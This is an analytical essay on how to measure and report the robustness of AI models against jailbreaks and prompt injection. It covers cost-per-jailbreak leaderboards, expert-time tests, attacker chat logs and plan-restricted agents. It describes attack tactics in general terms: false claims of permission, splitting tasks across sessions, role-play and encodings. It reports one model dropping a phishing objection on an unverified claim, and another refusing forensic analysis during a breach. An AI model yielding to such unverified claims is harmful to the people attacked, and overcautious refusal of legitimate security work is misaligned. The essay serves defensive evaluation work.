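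## What crude tests can still show, and how to measure the cost of an attack

A test built from old or simple attacks can cheaply show that a defence is insecure, but it cannot show that one is secure. Let *C* be the lowest price at which anyone could break a defence. If a tester breaks it for $300, *C* is at most $300, whatever other attacks exist. If the tester spends $300 and fails, *C* might still be $5, because somebody else may know a better attack.

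FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, based a minimum standard for language models on this difference. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) argue that a model that fails the standard's tests lacks protection that other developers already provide, though passing them does not make a model secure. Failure is especially serious for a downloadable model. As *Security Stress Test* notes, the developer cannot patch copies already in use, so one shared attack can keep working indefinitely.

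Fixed tests also let developers compare versions of a model. Timm and colleagues ran the same attacks on Grok 4.3 and its successor, Grok 4.5. Of the attacks chosen by an experienced tester, ten worked reliably on Grok 4.3 for requests about biological threats, and none did on Grok 4.5. In the other four areas of the test, the newer model was about as vulnerable or more so. Running such a test before each release would show developers which areas an update had failed to improve. A better score is weaker evidence than a worse one, because developers can raise the score by training the model on the test's own attacks.

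### What real attackers do

Another argument for crude tests is that many attackers have little skill. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that involved adversarial examples or gradients. They also studied a security company's phishing detector, which compares web pages with those of well-known brands. In July 2022 alone, the detector gave uncertain results for some 9,000 phishing pages. According to Apruzzese and colleagues, the vast majority of these pages differed from anything in the detector's training data. In a small sample of the rest, they found tricks that had been around for decades.

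They add that real attackers may use gradients even if no one can prove it. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the finding for systems that detect network intrusions, where an outsider has neither the model nor an easy way to query it. But an attacker can adapt without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who tries random changes and keeps the best. The spammers who tested their templates on a private copy of SpamAssassin needed no mathematics.

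In August 2026, Cisco's threat research group, Talos, published an analysis of prompts recovered from attackers' machines. The hackers had exposed the logs by accident, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026). Talos found no sophisticated encoding. Most often, users claimed to own the target or to have permission to attack it, or described the work as a security contest or a bug bounty, in which companies pay for reports of flaws. Others split a task across several sessions or described it in neutral words. In one case, a model warned that a bulk-mail campaign resembled phishing, then dropped the objection when the user claimed, without evidence, that the recipients were former customers.

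Talos concludes that the models' safeguards gave little protection, but its own cases are more mixed. One model repeatedly refused to keep helping the operator of a network of hijacked televisions, though it had already built the basic attack tool. Another refused to run an exploit against a live website without written authorisation. Talos does not report how many logs it collected or what share of harmful requests succeeded, and its sample consists of people who carelessly left their logs exposed. The analysis is good evidence that simple methods often work, but it cannot show how common they are among all attackers.

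False claims of permission take no skill to write, but they are hard to detect. They are in ordinary English, so a perplexity filter has nothing to flag. An honest security tester may write the same sentence, so a guard model that blocks such claims will block professionals too. A test made of gibberish and encoded text would not include these claims. In *AI Guardrails Don't Need to Be Hacked, Just Asked Nicely*, the consultancy Convective sensibly recommends testing plain claims of authority first.

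Badly made attacks can also get past an automated detector. Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues (2023), in *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?*, obtained hundreds of phishing pages that a commercial detector had not blocked automatically, most of them badly made. The team showed a selection to 126 people without mentioning phishing. Most participants easily recognised some of the pages as phishing, but other pages deceived nearly everyone, including IT experts. The team suggests that developers prioritise pages that fool both the detector and its users.

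Apruzzese and colleagues see value in defences that stop only attackers with limited knowledge, because such attackers are more common. This argument is sound for spam, where each message blocked is a small gain. It is weaker where one successful attack could do great harm, or where one skilled attacker can publish a method that others can use.

### Better ways to report a test

Cisco (2026) proposes that developers publish attack success rates by family with every model release, and that a person review any model whose rates differ by more than 15 percentage points between test regimes. The failures in earlier sections suggest a fuller report:

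- **Every family separately, with the worst one prominent.** An attacker will look for the worst one.
- **At least one family held out from tuning.** The developer has to leave out every attack that works in the same way, not just the exact prompts. Once the developer adjusts the defence in response to the result, that family no longer counts as held out.
- **Success at several budgets.** A curve of success against attempts, money or hours shows whether a defence stops attackers or only delays them.
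- **Testers who know how the defence works.** They should have its design, and enough time to use it.
- **False positives at the same threshold.** The harmless inputs should resemble those the system will receive in use.

The following table applies this to two defences. All the numbers are invented.

| Measure | Defence A | Defence B |
|---|---|---|
| Success of gibberish | 0% | 4% |
| Success of known templates | 1% | 5% |
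| Success of fluent rewrites | 8% | 9% |
| Success of a held-out family (attacks over several messages) | 45% | 14% |
| Informed testers, after 1 hour | 30% | 10% |
| Informed testers, after 10 hours | 70% | 25% |
| Informed testers, after 40 hours | 90% | 60% |
| Harmless inputs flagged | 1% | 3% |

If the developers had tested only the first three families, they would have reported average attack success rates of 3% for A and 6% for B, and A would have looked twice as good. The held-out family reverses the order, which suggests that A's developer had tuned it closely to the attacks in the sample. Informed testers also do much better against A. Neither defence withstands a full week's work, so B is a reasonable choice only if most attackers would give up sooner.

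B also flags three times as many harmless inputs, so on 100,000 harmless requests a day it would raise 3,000 false alarms instead of 1,000. A fairer comparison would set both thresholds to flag 1% of harmless inputs and repeat the attacks. False alarms can hinder security work. Cisco Talos describes a breach at the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, in which a commercial language model's refusal to analyse forensic data delayed the response.

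Researchers usually measure an attacker's budget in queries, but Apruzzese and colleagues show that this can be misleading. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector, the winning team needed only 320 queries but was the last of the leading teams to submit, while the third-placed team used 608 and was the first. Both teams relied on their knowledge of phishing. Apruzzese and colleagues also reviewed 88 papers on adversarial machine learning from leading security conferences. Only three gave a cost in money, and none counted human effort.

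### The price of a jailbreak

FAR.AI's leaderboard, launched in July 2026, puts a price in dollars on breaking a model. Timm and colleagues collected 67 building blocks of known jailbreaks, such as role-play settings, text encodings and follow-up messages. They then combined them into 1,500 attacks, 1,000 at random and 500 chosen by one experienced tester. The harmful requests covered five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks. Each attack went through up to three stages:

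1. The team tried it on eight requests in each area, and kept it for any area where it worked on at least half.
2. It tried the survivors on 24 other requests in that area, again requiring half.
3. It ran the remaining attacks on all 72 requests in the area. An attack that worked on at least 75% counted as a universal jailbreak.

Running every attack on every request would have taken 540,000 conversations per model. The first stage took 60,000.

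| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random (of 1,000) | Universal jailbreaks, chosen (of 500) | Average spend per random jailbreak found | Stricter estimate, by area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 | $102–206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 | $307–581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found | Over $14,200 |

The ranges for Grok and Gemini leave out biology, where the random search found no universal jailbreak on either. The headline that two models broke for under $300 uses the average spend. The stricter estimate is the expected cost of finding one jailbreak and confirming that it works:

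Cost = *c* × [8 + *s*(103 − 8)] × (*n*/*W*) × *R*

Here *c* is the average price of an attempt, and *s* is the average chance that an attack passes the eight-request screen. An attack that passes needs 103 attempts in all, including the screen, to confirm that it is reliable. The pool contains *n* attacks, and *W* is the sum of their chances of passing both tests, so *n*/*W* is roughly how many attacks the attacker must try to find one that passes both. *R* raises the cost when the successful attacks are variants of one idea. With invented values of $0.05 for *c*, 10% for *s*, 40 for *n*/*W* and 1.5 for *R*, the attacker makes an average of 17.5 attempts per attack and spends about $52.

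The estimated cost of an attack depends heavily on how it is measured. For cyberattacks on Grok 4.5, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives $24, the stricter estimate is $206, and an attacker who skipped the quick screen would spend $954. The models ranked in the same order under every setting the team tried, so the ranking is more reliable than the dollar figures. Those figures assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's toolkit, so they understate the cost for anyone without it. However, random search overstates the cost for an experienced attacker, who might need only one or two tries. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the chosen attacks were universal in at least one area, compared with 6% of the random ones.

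The announcement also overstates one result by describing the $58 attack on Grok as working in every area. An attack needed to work in only one area to count, and none was universal for biology.

The $14,200 is best read as a rough limit on what this search could detect. If none of 1,000 random attacks works, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of attacks in the pool would work, so a random search would need at least about 330 candidates on average to find one that does. That estimate doesn't cover attacks from outside the pool. Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks because of their expense, while acknowledging that these can be particularly effective against the strongest models. The published limit is also identical for all four models, including Grok and Gemini in biology, although the formula depends on each model's prices.

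The team checked its automated judge against human labels and found that it wrongly counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes. That is far too few to produce a score of 75%, so the jailbreaks on Grok and Gemini are real. But the judge also missed 23.6% of true successes, and 33% in biology. If it missed a third of every attack's successes in biology, an attack that always worked would score about 67%, below the 75% threshold. Ten attacks on Grok 4.3 did reach the threshold, so it was attainable, but the absence of universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.5 and Gemini deserves some doubt. Missed successes are less likely to explain the clean results for Claude and GPT, because people who checked 200 responses from earlier versions of the two found no successful jailbreaks.

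### Expert time

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, measures how long its specialists take to find a universal jailbreak. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) compares two models released six months apart. Breaking the first took about ten minutes with an already public attack, while breaking the second took more than seven hours. Even so, the team had broken every model it tested.

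The times also varied within a single model, which took about five hours to break for a narrow set of biological requests and ten minutes for other harmful ones. The latest models from different companies took from 30 minutes to five hours. Davies attributes the improvement mainly to companies' investment in particular safeguards, such as separate classifiers, because a model's general ability predicted little about its resistance. In a contest the institute ran with Gray Swan, ability accounted for about 10% of the variation in robustness.

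Hours of expert work include the human effort that a count of queries leaves out, and specialists can adapt to the defence. But the results depend on who the specialists are. Davies calls the measure rough and notes that his team's methods become more sophisticated as defences improve, so seven hours against a later model may reflect a greater improvement in defences than the figure suggests. Hours are also hard to compare with FAR.AI's dollar figures. At an assumed $200 an hour, seven hours of work would cost $1,400, a tenth of the limit from random search. The two tests used different models, so this does not estimate the cost of breaking Claude Fable 5, but it shows how directed work could cost less than a random search.

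### What a safety index can support

Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a broader score, the Safety Index, on 1 December. It combines four public evaluations with one by Artificial Analysis that tests whether refusals hold under common adversarial techniques. The score averages the refusal rate on harmful requests and the answer rate on harmless ones, with more weight on refusals. Including the answer rate prevents a model from getting the top score by refusing everything. The first version covers only harms that nearly everyone condemns, and Artificial Analysis plans to add more sophisticated attacks later.

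Much of the index tests requests that use no special techniques, so a model can score well overall and still resist disguised requests poorly. The index may also compare open and proprietary models unequally, because Artificial Analysis runs open models locally without separate safety classifiers but reaches proprietary models through their developers' services, which may include such classifiers. Adding a guard model to an open model could change its result.

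| Score | What a bad result supports | What a good result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Index | The model mishandles plain or commonly disguised requests, or refuses too many harmless ones | The model suits ordinary use in the areas tested |
| FAR.AI's cost | Someone with a similar toolkit can break the model at roughly this price | Random search through these building blocks is expensive |
| Expert time | Specialists can break the model within this time | This team, with its methods at the time, needed that long |

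Small differences on an index mean little. The security company F5 also ranks models by their resistance to common attacks. In its *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, the models in third and fifth place both score about 93 and are only 0.26 points apart. Grok 4.7, which is newer than the models FAR.AI tested, ranks third. F5 uses different attacks from FAR.AI, so this ranking does not establish that Grok's developer has fixed the weaknesses FAR.AI found. Repeating FAR.AI's test on Grok 4.7 would be better evidence.

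### Limiting what untrusted text can do

A defence can also let the hostile text through and restrict what the agent does next. CaMeL and similar systems do this by having the agent fix its plan before it reads untrusted material. Suppose a user asks for a summary of the latest email. The plan is to open the email, summarise it and show the result. If the email contains a request for the user's passport number, the surrounding software will not send it, because the plan has no step for sending anything.

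This protection doesn't depend on how the attack is worded, so nobody has to calibrate it on a sample of attacks. It depends on whether the software enforces the plan. But an attacker can still make the summary false. And if the user asks the agent to reply to whatever address the email gives, the attacker chooses the address, unless a further rule limits where the data may go.

The main drawback of a fixed plan is that the agent completes fewer tasks, since it cannot carry out a request such as "do what the checklist in this document says". Filters can also reduce the number of tasks completed, as the results for PIGuard showed.

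Whether a restriction is worth its cost depends on what the agent can damage. Suppose it lowers the share of tasks completed by *c* and the attack success rate by *r*, a fraction *q* of inputs are attacks, and a successful attack does as much harm as *H* failed tasks. The restriction pays off when

*q* × *r* × *H* > *c*

If one input in a thousand is an attack, and the restriction lowers the attack success rate by 50 percentage points but the task completion rate by 15, *H* must be more than 300 for the restriction to be worthwhile. An agent with access to a bank account would probably meet that condition, but one that sorts newsletters would not.

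Restricting a model's permissions does little against a jailbreak whose harm lies in the answer itself, because the model needs no tools to give that answer. It can help when the user needs a tool that someone else controls. Convective suggests checking a security tester's authorisation in a separate system before the agent gets access to a sensitive tool, so that claiming to be authorised in the conversation is not enough. Many of the people in Talos's logs ran agents on their own machines, where nobody else could impose such a check, and one switched to a model without safeguards when the first model refused.

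### Claims that others can check

No finite test can prove a defence secure. Apruzzese and colleagues go further, holding that any attack will succeed given enough resources and that the purpose of a defence is to increase the resources an attacker needs. A developer can still make a narrower claim, for example that five informed teams, each with 40 hours and 10,000 queries, failed to get answers to more than 10% of a stated list of requests, against a defence with a false positive rate of 1%. Another team can refute this by succeeding within the same limits. Nobody can settle a claim that a model is simply "robust", because it doesn't specify what result would refute it.

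A checkable claim may still be weak. If *k* teams all fail, and the next team is like a random draw from the same group, the 95% upper limit on its chance of success is 1 − 0.05^(1/*k*). That limit is 45% for five teams, and it takes 59 failures to bring it down to 5%. Even then, it does not apply to a team with better methods. The claim should also be dated, since a budget that was too small last year may be enough once better attacks or cheaper automated testers are available.

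Others also need enough detail to repeat the test. FAR.AI redacted the working attacks from its public report to prevent misuse, so the public cannot check its results closely. It offers the full version to developers, governments, safety institutes and established security researchers.
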